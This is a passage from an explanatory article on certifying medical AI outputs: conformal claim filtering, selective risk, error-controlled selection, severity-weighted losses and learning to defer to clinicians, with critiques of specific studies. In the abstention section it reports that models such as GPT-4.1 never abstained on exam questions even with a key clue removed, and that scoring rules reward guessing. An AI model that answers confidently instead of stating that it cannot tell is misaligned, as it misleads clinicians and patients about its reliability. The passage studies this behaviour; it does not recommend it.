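| X-rays: findings present | 0.998 | 52.1% |
| X-rays: findings absent | above 0.999 | 62.6% |
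| X-rays: uncertain findings | no cutoff was enough | 100% |

No single confidence level would suit all the label sections. When Shrestha and Kim pooled the sections, only 2.3% of all items were wrong, so a cutoff of 0.38 met the 5% error limit and kept nearly every item. That included the items on pediatric use, of which only 74.3% were right.

The cutoff also depended on the model. On the X-ray reports, with all categories pooled and a 10% limit, 59.3% of GPT-4.1's items went to a person. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the figure was 19.6%, mainly because its confidence better separated right items from wrong ones. With a 5% limit, all items from both models went to a person.

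On the test half of the data, both models exceeded the 10% limit: 12.4% of accepted items were wrong for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Llama. Shrestha and Kim describe the limit as guaranteed, but their rule picks the loosest cutoff that met it on the calibration half, with no margin for sampling error. The rule also treats items as separate cases, although many come from the same report.

### Warnings a filter cannot restore

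Contraindications, drug interactions and uncertain findings are among the things a clinician most needs to see. A filter that deleted doubtful claims could remove "cannot exclude a collapsed lung" from a report, and every remaining sentence might still be true. In Shrestha and Kim's system, a person reviews the doubtful claims instead.

Claim filtering also can't add a warning that the model left out. The shingles answer omits who should avoid the vaccine, and no choice of threshold will supply that information. Chen and colleagues also note that filtering in general can remove false statements but can't supply missing ones. Their measure of sufficient correctness detects some omissions after the fact but doesn't limit how often they occur.

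This method is hard to extend to omissions for mathematical reasons. Cherian and colleagues extend their guarantee from false claims to other kinds of harm, such as toxic content, on two conditions: an empty answer must do no harm, and adding claims must never reduce the harm. Omissions violate both, because an empty answer leaves out every warning, and adding a missing warning makes the answer safer. A guarantee against omissions would need a list of what the answer to each calibration case should contain, and a rule for adding text or handing the case over when something is missing.

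### True claims that mislead together

The shingles answer says that the vaccine comes in two doses and that people should have it once in their lifetime. If a filter deleted the claim about doses and kept the other, the remaining claim would be just as true, but a reader could easily conclude that one injection is enough.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) worked on a related problem in mathematics in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. In one of their examples, a solution derives two expressions for the slope of a line and sets them equal. Ordinary filtering deleted the second expression but kept the step that refers to it, so the reader could no longer follow the argument. Their method therefore requires each claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it.

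To enforce this, GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The filter then chooses only among groups in which every claim appears with all the claims it depends on, and calibrates that choice in the usual way. On competition mathematics and similar problems, the method reached 90% under the stricter definition and kept at least 80% of the claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues can't ensure that every graph is right, but they found the graphs good enough in practice.

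The same approach might help with a medical answer such as "her kidneys are clearing the drug slowly, so halve the dose", where the advice should be removed if its reason is. But few medical recommendations follow from their premises as strictly as a line of algebra does, so people would disagree more about which claims depend on which. The method also wouldn't catch the shingles error, because "once in a lifetime" doesn't depend on the sentence about doses. A coherent answer can still leave out the fact that would change how a reader understands it.

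### Who decided what was true

Every safe threshold depends on a judgment of which claims are false. Mohri and Hashimoto state that their guarantee works with any judge, whether an expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact checker. The guarantee therefore holds relative to the chosen judge's verdicts.

In the medical experiment by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also labelled their claims by checking whether a reference answer supported them. Language models also wrote many of the reference answers, though physicians wrote the gold-standard ones for 201 questions. A true claim could count as false if the reference answer omitted it. If both answers contained the same error, the false claim could count as true, and the calibration would not reveal the mistake.

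It matters both when a judge approves false claims and when a judge rejects true ones. If a judge approves 90 of 100 filtered answers but misses a false claim in 9 of them, only 81 of the approved answers are free of false claims. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, an entirely true answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of having at least one claim marked false. If that claim has a high score, it raises the answer's safe threshold, so careless labelling can cause the filter to delete far too much.

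Chen and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-nano, against two graduate students on 200 claims from the biographies. It agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The model was therefore about as good a judge as either student. But a 95% guarantee means less when it relies on labels that two careful people would disagree about more than a quarter of the time.

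Medical claims can be just as debatable. In an example from Noh and colleagues, a model says that amitriptyline, an antidepressant, is not used for anxiety disorders, and this claim is labeled "false". Doctors sometimes prescribe it for anxiety, but a judge considering only its licensed uses could reasonably call the claim true.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a September study with 60 general-knowledge questions, uses a stricter standard for truth. Its automated judge labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts as true. This guards against unsupported claims but also penalizes true ones that the judge can't verify.

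The judge may also have influenced Shrestha and Kim's main finding, that GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels and overconfident on the X-ray reports. They attribute the reversal to the documents, since labels follow a standard format and radiologists write in shorthand. But GPT-5-mini judged the label items, whereas the X-ray items had to match physicians' annotations exactly in wording and category. Because both the documents and the judging method differed, the study can't show how much each contributed. The study's 2025 forerunner, *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, covered 10,000 visits at 898 clinical practices and also used a language model as the judge.

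Physicians could label the calibration answers instead, but 500 answers with 20 claims each would require 10,000 judgments, or about 170 hours of work at one minute per claim. Checking whether two physicians agree would take more time.

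## Certifying which outputs can be used unchecked

A clinic that stops checking needs a limit on the error rate among the answers it acts on, and coverage doesn't provide one. Suppose a model returns prediction sets for 1,000 patients at 90% coverage, so 100 of the sets miss the right answer. The clinic acts only on the 600 sets that hold a single answer. All 100 misses could be among those 600, because a larger set has more chances to include the right answer. One in six of the answers acted on would then be wrong, even with 90% coverage. Mariya's one-option lists are a real example of this problem, and empty answers cause the same problem in claim filtering.

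### Selective risk and answer rate

Selective classification limits errors among the answered cases directly, with a rule for when to release an answer and when to abstain. C. K. Chow proposed such a rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. It compares two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs w, a review by a person costs r, and the model's answer has probability p of being right. Releasing the answer then costs (1 − p)w on average, which is less than the cost of a review only when

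p > 1 − r/w.

If a wrong answer is as bad as having to review 20 outputs, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities and agreed costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argued that meaningful costs are often hard to set, and let the user choose an acceptable error rate instead. The relevant error rate is the selective risk:

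selective risk = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered).

The denominator is the answer rate. In the 1,000-patient example, the selective risk is 0.10/0.60, or about 17%, at an answer rate of 60%.

A stricter confidence threshold lowers the answer rate and usually the selective risk too. Plotting the two against each other for every threshold shows how useful the model's confidence is. The resulting curve depends only on how confidence ranks the cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two rankings for the same image classifier. At an answer rate of 60%, ranking by the model's top probability gave a selective risk of 10%. Ranking by how much the answer varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network gave more than 20%.

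### From a promising threshold to a guaranteed one

A hospital could draw this curve from past cases and use it to pick a threshold, but the observed risk at that threshold might be low partly by luck. Suppose that at one threshold the model would have answered 400 past cases, 8 of them wrongly, for an observed selective risk of 2%. If the true risk were 3.6%, the hospital would still see 8 or fewer errors about 5% of the time. So the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true risk is below about 3.6%.

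The more thresholds the hospital tries, the more likely it is that one will look safe by luck. If it tries ten, it can divide the 5% allowance among them, which raises the bound at this threshold to about 4.6%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm also divides the allowance, but it searches by repeated halving so that it tests few thresholds. They tried it on a classifier that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy, and allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. With a 1% limit on selective risk, the classifier answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it answered 96%.

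Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, extended the approach to almost any kind of error. The user chooses a loss, which is a number that is high when an output is bad, and the risk is the average loss over new cases. For each threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk is above alpha. It keeps only thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis, and limits the chance of even one false rejection to delta. Whichever threshold the user then picks,

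P(risk ≤ alpha) ≥ 1 − delta,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. A hospital that sets delta at 5% accepts a 1 in 20 chance of having calibrated on a misleading set of cases.

The order in which a hospital tests thresholds can affect which ones pass. In the example with 8 errors in 400, an exact test of a 4% limit gives a p-value of about 2%, meaning that 8 or fewer errors would occur about 2% of the time if the true risk were 4%. With ten thresholds and an equal split of the 5% allowance, each p-value has to be below 0.5%, so this threshold fails. The hospital can instead start from the strictest threshold and work down, stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5% allowance, and this threshold passes as long as all the stricter ones did. The hospital has to fix this order before it looks at the calibration results.

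Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer cases. It keeps the risk below alpha on average over possible calibration sets, just as conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average. For a simple count of errors, the threshold must satisfy (errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ alpha. With 500 calibration cases and a 2% limit, this allows 9 errors. A hospital that wanted 95% confidence that its own threshold met the limit could allow only 4.

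The standard method also requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk, the error rate among unchecked answers, can increase because a stricter threshold can remove right answers and leave wrong ones. The share of all patients who get an unchecked wrong answer meets the requirement but is less useful. If a system answers only 10% of cases, a 2% limit on that share allows one in five of its answers to be wrong.

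### Certifying whole reports

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) adapts conformal selection to generated text. Unlike claim filtering, it leaves every text unchanged and certifies some as fit for use. "Alignment" here means that an output meets a chosen standard, such as agreement with a radiologist's report. The method has four steps.

1. Label past outputs. Run the model on past cases and mark each output good or bad by comparing it with a human reference.
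2. Train a quality predictor. Use some of these cases to train a small model that estimates how likely an output is to be good, from clues such as how well repeated outputs agree. Keep the other n cases for calibration.
3. Give each new output a p-value. Count the bad calibration outputs with a predicted quality at least as high as the new one's. If there are b of them, the conformal p-value is (b + 1)/(n + 1). A small value means that few bad outputs look this good.
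4. Choose a cut-off with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once. Sort the p-values of the m new outputs from low to high, find the largest k for which the k-th value is at most alpha × k/m, and certify the first k outputs.

For example, a hospital has 200 calibration reports and 100 new ones, and accepts a 10% error level. Seven bad calibration reports have a predicted quality at least as high as that of the 40th-best new report, so the new report's p-value is (7 + 1)/(200 + 1), or 0.0398. This is below the cut-off for the 40th report, 0.10 × 40/100 = 0.04, so the report passes. If no lower-ranked report passes, the hospital certifies 40 reports and sends 60 to a radiologist. The reasoning is that if about 4% of all reports are bad but have a predicted quality this high, then about 4 of the 100 new ones will be, which is 10% of the 40 certified.

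When the new cases and the calibration cases are exchangeable, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below alpha. That rate is close to the selective risk for large batches but can be lower for small ones, because it averages over batches and counts a batch with no certified outputs as zero. Suppose a system certifies nothing on half of all days, and on the others certifies ten reports, two of them bad. The false discovery rate is 10%, but 20% of the certified reports are bad. With a batch of one, the rate is the probability that an output is both certified and bad. A clinic that decides patient by patient would therefore limit errors as a share of all patients, not of the outputs it acts on. The method is much better suited to large batches, such as an overnight queue of several hundred scans.

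### Two errors allowed in fourteen findings

Gui and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. They used 43,300 images to fine-tune a small image-and-text model built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model wrote ten reports for each new X-ray, and the method was used to assess the first, with agreement among all ten as evidence of quality. Over 500 repetitions, the false discovery rate stayed close to its target. About 500 reference cases were enough, of which 150 were used for calibration.

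The method certified a smaller share of the good outputs on X-rays than on trivia questions. With a 5% target, it certified about half of the good trivia answers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and almost none from an older, weaker model. Using the models' own stated confidence as the cut-off exceeded the limit and found fewer good answers. Current models should do better on all these tasks, but they would need new calibration sets.

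The limit applies to reports that failed a test based on CheXbert, a program that converts a report into 14 yes-or-no labels. A generated report passed if at least 12 of its labels matched those from the radiologist's report, so a certified report could contain two errors. A report that called a film normal could pass even if the patient had a collapsed lung, because it would differ from the radiologist's report only on "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) and "no finding".

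*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, November 2026) compared scores of this kind with radiologists' judgments. MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model from Google, wrote ten reports for each of 97 X-ray studies. Two radiologists checked the reports against the images and judged 12 categories of finding, including whether each one mattered for the patient. They found 39.4% of the reports acceptable. A score based on CheXbert's positive labels did not correlate positively with their verdicts (−0.13, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.09). The best of the 14 automatic scores, which looks for clinically significant errors, had a correlation of 0.70.

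The study used only one model and a different CheXbert score from the 12-of-14 rule, so it doesn't directly test the earlier certificates. But it suggests that a hospital could certify reports with a valid 5% limit and still not know how many of them a radiologist would accept. The radiologists also judged 30 of the 97 original human reports unacceptable, which is a problem for any method that treats the original reports as correct.

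### Acting on some patients and listing diagnoses for the rest

Researchers have since applied the approach to medical foundation models, which are large models trained on broad medical data and then adapted to particular tasks. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, a 2026 study from Harvard, presents StratCP, a method that divides patients into two groups. For the first group, it selects diagnoses to act on and limits the false discovery rate, much as Conformal Alignment does. It hands over the other patients and returns prediction sets for them. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so StratCP calibrates their sets only on past patients it would also have handed over.

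*From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, by Jin, Moon and Zitnik, provides a practical test of the 1,000-patient example by comparing StratCP with ordinary conformal prediction, which acts whenever its set has one answer. In one task, the methods predicted from a microscope slide whether a brain tumour had a mutation in the IDH gene, which affects its classification. With a 5% error limit, 9.6% of the ordinary method's "mutant" calls were wrong, compared with 4.6% of StratCP's. On retinal images with 39 possible eye conditions, the ordinary method's error rate was within the limit at 4.0%, but it acted on about 98 patients, compared with 119 for StratCP. Acting on one-answer sets can therefore be safe enough in practice, but the coverage guarantee does not ensure it.

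A related paper on health-record models, also titled *Act or Defer* (2026), sets a separate limit for each predicted outcome and reports the largest gains on rarer and higher-stakes outcomes. All these tasks have a fixed set of possible answers, which avoids most of the difficulty of deciding what counts as a correct report. Jin and colleagues list prospective trials as future work.

### Confident answers about rare conditions

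Selection works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested this for 25 conditions in intensive-care patients, with models that used health records, chest X-rays or both. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

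Setting aside the least certain cases lowered the AUROC of all five basic models, on average across thresholds, when it should have raised it. MedFuse, the best of the five, fell from 0.739 on all cases to an average of 0.705. Part of this decline may come from the measure, because AUROC becomes unstable when almost none of the remaining patients have the condition.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute poor performance under selection to poor calibration on rarer conditions. MedFuse's average calibration error was 2.1 percentage points overall, but 49.2 points among patients who had the condition and 8.9 among those who didn't. Conditions with a larger error among affected patients also did worse under selection. However, even a perfectly calibrated model can show such a gap. If 6% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 6% probability, its calibration error is zero overall,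 but 94 points among patients with the condition and 6 among the others. MedFuse's errors for "other upper respiratory disease" were close to this pattern, at 0.7 points overall, 92.1 among patients with the condition and 5.5 among the others. For that condition, the model's main weakness seems to be that it barely separates patients who are ill from those who aren't.

The danger to patients is the same under either explanation. If a model gives a sick patient a 6% chance of having the disease, that counts as high confidence that the patient is healthy, so a selection rule releases the wrong answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition and the model classifies all 1,000 as free of it. Its selective risk is 5%, which meets a 5% limit, but it has missed every patient who needed treatment.

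Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised MedFuse's average under selection to 0.764, but the gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant. The models were small and specialized, and all the data came from one intensive-care benchmark, so frontier models may well separate these patients better. A hospital would have to check how well a model separates patients for each condition, because an overall error rate doesn't show this.

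### How many error-free cases a rare harm requires

Checking for a rare harm takes a lot of data, even if the system never makes a mistake. Suppose a clinic reviews n outputs and finds no harm in any of them. If the true rate of harm were h, the probability of that result would be (1 − h)ⁿ. The clinic can rule out a rate of h or more with 95% confidence once this probability is no higher than 5%, which requires

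n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − h).

If none of the reviewed outputs is harmful, a 1% limit requires 299 reviews and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995, or roughly 3 divided by the limit. If one is harmful, the 1% limit requires 473.

Only cases in which the harm could have happened count towards n. To limit the share of melanomas that the system misses, the clinic needs 299 patients with melanoma. If 1 in 50 of its patients has melanoma, it needs about 15,000 patients in total.

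Li and Yu (2026) worked out these requirements for three sets of medical images in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*. They defined a severe error as a harmful action on a patient with a serious condition, such as sending a melanoma to routine follow-up. They needed more cases than the simple formula gives because they tested many candidate decision rules at once and corrected for the multiple tests. The table shows how many severe cases each task would need if the system made no errors.

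| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for a 1% limit | Needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 366 | 1,233 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 | 199 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 65 | 918 | 180 |

No task had enough cases to certify a 1% limit. With a 5% limit, Li and Yu could certify the chest X-ray and skin-lesion systems, but not the eye system, even though it made no severe errors. If they had cut the chest X-ray candidates to one before testing, a 1% limit would have required 459 cases instead of 1,233, which is still more than they had.

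The skin images included only 42 calibration cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The system handled all 42 acceptably, but the true error rate could still have been as high as 21.6% after the correction, and 6.9% even without it. Li and Yu therefore refused to certify a 5% limit for that cancer, though they certified one for severe skin conditions overall.

### Weighting errors by the harm they do

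Counting a harmful dose and an equivalent tablet as one error each can make the more dangerous of two systems look safer. Suppose one system makes 20 errors in 1,000 drug orders, of which 18 swap one tablet for an equivalent and 2 are dangerous overdoses. Another makes 10 errors in 1,000 orders, all dangerous overdoses. The second has half the error rate but causes five times as many overdoses. The same thing happens with X-ray reports. Kontogeorgis and colleagues point out that CheXbert counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each.

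A severity-weighted loss scores each error by its harm. If a dangerous overdose counts as 1 and a harmless swap as 0.01, the first system's average loss is (2 + 0.18)/1,000, or about 0.002, and the second's is 0.010, so the more dangerous system now has the higher loss.

Weights also change which individual outputs are safe to release. Suppose a model gives a skin lesion a 97% chance of being harmless and a 3% chance of being melanoma. A system with a 95% confidence threshold would release the answer "harmless". But if missing a melanoma is as bad as doing 100 reviews, the expected harm of releasing that answer equals 0.03 × 100 = 3 reviews. Checking the case takes only one, so the system should hand it over for review.

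*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) provides guarantees for such graded losses. For each new output, the method uses the calibration cases to compute a non-negative number e, constructed so that e × L averages at most 1, where L is the output's unknown loss. The system releases the output only if e is at least 1/alpha. For every released output, alpha × e is at least 1, so L is at most alpha × e × L. The loss from released outputs therefore averages at most alpha across all patients, including those whose outputs the system withholds.

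That version suits a hospital with a fixed limit on total harm, but it allows a system to release a few very risky outputs. A second version instead limits the average loss per released output, extending the false discovery rate to losses between 0 and 1. Clinics that want every released output to be low-risk would need the second version.

Weighting doesn't reduce the amount of data required. A calibration set without any dangerous errors still can't rule out rare ones, so certifying an average loss below 0.001 still takes about 3,000 cases. With a weighted average, a system could also offset more overdoses by making fewer harmless swaps, because one overdose counts the same as 100 swaps under the weights above.

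Li and Yu avoid this trade-off by limiting severe errors separately and using cost scores only to choose among actions. For melanoma, five clinicians helped to set costs of 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for a dermatology referral, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for urgent specialist care. On the COVID-19 X-rays, a severe error meant taking no action on an abnormal film. An earlier method that considered only costs made this error on 4.68% of abnormal films, and adding a penalty for severe errors reduced the rate to 0.54%. The average cost of the chosen actions rose from 0.39 to 1.18 because more patients received treatment or tests they didn't need. Always taking the safest action would have raised the average to 2.94.

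The results depended heavily on the penalties Li and Yu chose. When they halved the penalty for harmful actions on abnormal films, severe errors rose to about 3%, and no candidate rule met the 1% limit even on the calibration data. They also tried adding an option to refer the patient to a specialist, which they counted as harmless. This lowered the average penalty considerably, but when they set the penalty for referral low enough, the system referred every patient.

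## Training systems to abstain or hand a case over

How useful a certified threshold is depends on how well the score behind it ranks outputs from safest to most doubtful. Developers can make a system hold back the doubtful ones in three ways. They can prompt or train the model to say that it doesn't know. They can add a separate program that estimates how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. Or they can have that program also estimate how well the clinician would do, and hand over only the cases in which a clinician would help.

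The last two designs differ most on cases that are hard for both the model and the clinician. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of reading a scan correctly and the radiologist on duty has a 70% chance. A program that looks only for likely model errors might hand the scan to the radiologist, which would make a wrong reading more likely.

### Asking the model to say it does not know

MedAbstain, the benchmark in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tests the simplest design by giving models the option to abstain on medical exam questions. It uses 1,007 questions from MedQA, which draws on professional licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. Each question has four versions: the original, one with the option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini removed the most informative clue, and one with both changes. The table shows some of the MedQA results, for prompts without worked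 examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Right answers on original questions | Abstained, question complete | Abstained, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3% | 40.9% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5% | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8% | 22.2% | 27.9% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 0% | 0% |

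The most accurate models abstained least. GPT-4.1 never abstained, although it got 35% of the questions wrong when the clue was missing. Adding worked examples to the prompt, some with "abstain" as the right answer, didn't change this. Model size didn't reliably help either. The smallest Qwen3 model abstained often, but slightly more often when the question was complete, so its abstentions didn't indicate that information was missing.

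Abstaining isn't always right when a clue is missing, so human annotators checked 49 of the altered questions. They judged that an expert would abstain on 38. The Qwen models they assessed had abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11.

The prompt probably explains some of this, because it told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it. A hospital that wanted abstentions would not do that. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now. The result shows that adding an option to abstain is not enough, but it doesn't show how well a current model would abstain if the prompt encouraged it.

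The study also concludes that offering an option to abstain raises a model's uncertainty far more than removing a clue does. It measures uncertainty by the size of prediction sets at 90% coverage, but part of the increase comes from adding a sixth option to a five-option question. Even random sets would grow from an average of 4.5 answers to 5.4. The sets of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was right only 29% of the time, grew by 0.94, about as much as random sets would. For GPT-4.1, the result depended on the score used to build the sets. When the score was one minus the probability of an answer, adding the option enlarged the sets from 1.94 answers to 2.05, while removing the clue enlarged them to 2.65. With adaptive scores, the option added about one answer and removing the clue added none. A model can't abstain on a multiple-choice question without the option, but larger sets are weak evidence that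 the option makes it more cautious.

### Why guessing pays

Most exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On average, a guess then earns points equal to its probability of being right, so even a blind guess among five options earns 0.2 points, while abstaining earns none. Training a model on questions scored this way rewards it for guessing, and comparing models by accuracy alone makes the model that guesses look better.

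Deducting k points for each wrong answer changes the incentive. Answering then earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only if

p > k/(1 + k).

If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 19 points, the threshold rises to 95%. This is Chow's rule with the penalties expressed as exam marks.

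The best test of this explanation would be to train the same model with and without the deduction. The evidence from MedAbstain is less direct. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding right final answers, and *Knowing When to Abstain* reports that Qwen models abstained slightly less with "thinking" turned on. The paper calls this result consistent with AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues subtitled "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions".

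The Qwen comparison is doubtful, however. With a clue removed, Qwen3-14B abstained on 27.9% of MedQA questions without worked examples and 9.8% with them, and its reported "thinking" rate is halfway between, at 18.9%. Qwen3-8B abstained on 13.2% without worked examples and 28.9% with them, and its "thinking" rate is again halfway between, at 21.1%. The tables also give "thinking" results for Qwen2.5 models, which have no such mode. The reported difference may therefore come from the worked examples and not from reasoning.

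A hospital can't retrain a closed frontier model with a different scoring rule. It can prompt the model to answer only when it is at least 95% confident, but the hospital would have to test that figure on past cases, as with any other stated confidence.

### Calibrating a rule that looks for errors

A separate program can decide when a model should abstain, without any change to the model. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) base this decision on how well repeated answers agree. They ask the model the same question several times, then ask it which of its answers match. Each answer's score is the number of others that match it. The system returns the highest-scoring answer, or abstains if its score is below a threshold. Whether two answers match depends on the question. If someone asks for any European capital, "Paris"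 and "London" can count as equivalent. The method can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

A hospital could instead train a classifier on past cases to predict which answers are wrong. Either way, the score carries no guarantee until the hospital calibrates its threshold on cases it didn't use for training.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set the threshold by conformal risk control, which limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the questions answered (selective risk). The limit holds only on average over calibration sets. If the average risk is 5%, a hospital can use Markov's inequality to conclude with 95% confidence only that its own risk is at most 0.05/0.05, or 100%.

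A hospital can get a stronger guarantee by splitting the calibration set into three parts, finding a threshold from each and using the strictest. Each threshold has at most a 37% chance (1/e) of carrying a risk more than 2.72 (e) times the target. The strictest exceeds that level only if all three do, and the chance of that is at most 0.37³, or about 5%. With a 5% target, the hospital can then be 95% confident that its risk is at most 13.6%. More direct methods give tighter limits. In tests on non-medical questions with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, conformal abstention kept the error rate within its limit. On a task with long answers, it abstained less than rules based on the model's probabilities.

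*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) presents a method that limits selective risk itself. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, it calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate at each threshold it tests, then chooses the loosest threshold whose limit is no higher than alpha. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the error level is unattainable.

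The upper limit depends heavily on the formula used. For 8 errors in 400 answers, the exact formula for proportions gives 3.6% at 95% confidence, as in the earlier example. The simpler Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/delta)/2n) to the observed rate and gives 8.1%. The table shows results with the exact formula and a 5% limit on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, over 100 random divisions of the data. Answer rates and test errors are averages over the calibrations that found a threshold.

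| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Calibrations that found no threshold | Answer rate | Errors among test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 of 100 | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 of 100 | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 4 of 100 | 39.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 of 100 | 23.8% | 3.8% |

Qwen2.5-14B made fewer errors than Llama but could answer fewer questions within the limit, because its score was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration with Hoeffding's inequality never found a threshold for any of the three Qwen models. These are small, older models, and an answer counted as right if its sentence-similarity score was at least 0.6.

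The published algorithm also departs from the theorem. The theorem requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides the allowed failure probability among them. The algorithm tests every score in the calibration set as a threshold, allows each test the full failure probability, and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but fixed-sequence testing must stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues. A strict version couldn't start with a threshold that releases only the most confident answer, because showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% requires at least 59 answers without an error. A hospital would have to start with a threshold that releases considerably more than that, or use the method as the theorem states it.

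Under the theorem, a calibration that finds no threshold also counts as a success. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, calibrating Vicuna-13B to a 5% error limit produced a threshold in only 14 of 100 calibrations, and in those 14 the model's answers were wrong 5.5% of the time on average. A 95% guarantee would allow up to 5 in 100 calibrations to break the limit, and all 5 could be among the 14 that produced a threshold. If a hospital obtains a threshold only after several failed attempts, it has good reason to distrust that threshold.

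### When a clinician would do better

Learning to defer brings the clinician into the calculation. In Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the system learns when to answer and when to hand over by minimizing the cost of the combined decisions. Let r(x) be 1 if the system hands over case x and 0 if it answers. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a clinician's time costs t, the aim is to minimize the average of

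(1 − r(x)) × [model wrong] + r(x) × ([clinician wrong] + t),

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The best rule hands a case over when

P(clinician right | x) − P(model right | x) ≥ t.

Suppose we count a review as one fiftieth as bad as a wrong answer, so t is 0.02. If the model is 95% likely to be right and the clinician 99%, the system should hand the case over. If the figures are 80% and 70%, it should keep the case, even though the model is much less likely to be right than in the first example.

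A computer can't easily minimize this cost directly, because the number of errors jumps whenever a decision changes and otherwise stays flat. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother substitute. For the version without a time cost, the system treats "hand over" as one more possible answer and assigns a probability q to each. For every training case it minimizes

−log q(right answer) − [clinician right] × log q(hand over).

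The first term rewards the system for putting probability on the right answer, and the second for handing over cases that the clinician got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the same rule as the original objective. Training requires past cases with both a confirmed answer and the clinician's own answer. Clinicians' own answers may become scarce once they routinely see the model's output first.

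CoDoC, a system that Google researchers described in Nature Medicine in 2023, learned when to rely on a predictive imaging model and when to defer to the usual clinical workflow. It needed only the model's confidence, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for past cases, and it didn't require retraining the imaging model. In UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration for disagreements, at the same false-negative rate, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial systems. These results came from existing records, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the setting "hypothetical". No prospective trial of CoDoC seems to have followed.

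Later evidence is mixed. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI assistance on 92.3%. An ordinary hand-over rule matched the AI alone at 92.0%. When the rule could also choose a radiologist with AI assistance, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of decisions going to a person.

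The gain may save less work than the last figure suggests. A rule based only on which finding was in question, without the patient's image, also reached 97.5%. It had learned which reader was better at each finding, but not which patients were difficult. Because it sends the same findings to a radiologist on every film, a radiologist still has to open every film. On two larger datasets, the ordinary rule did beat both the AI and the radiologists, but Sun and colleagues simulated the AI's readings and the assisted readings for those datasets.

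### Fitted to yesterday's clinicians

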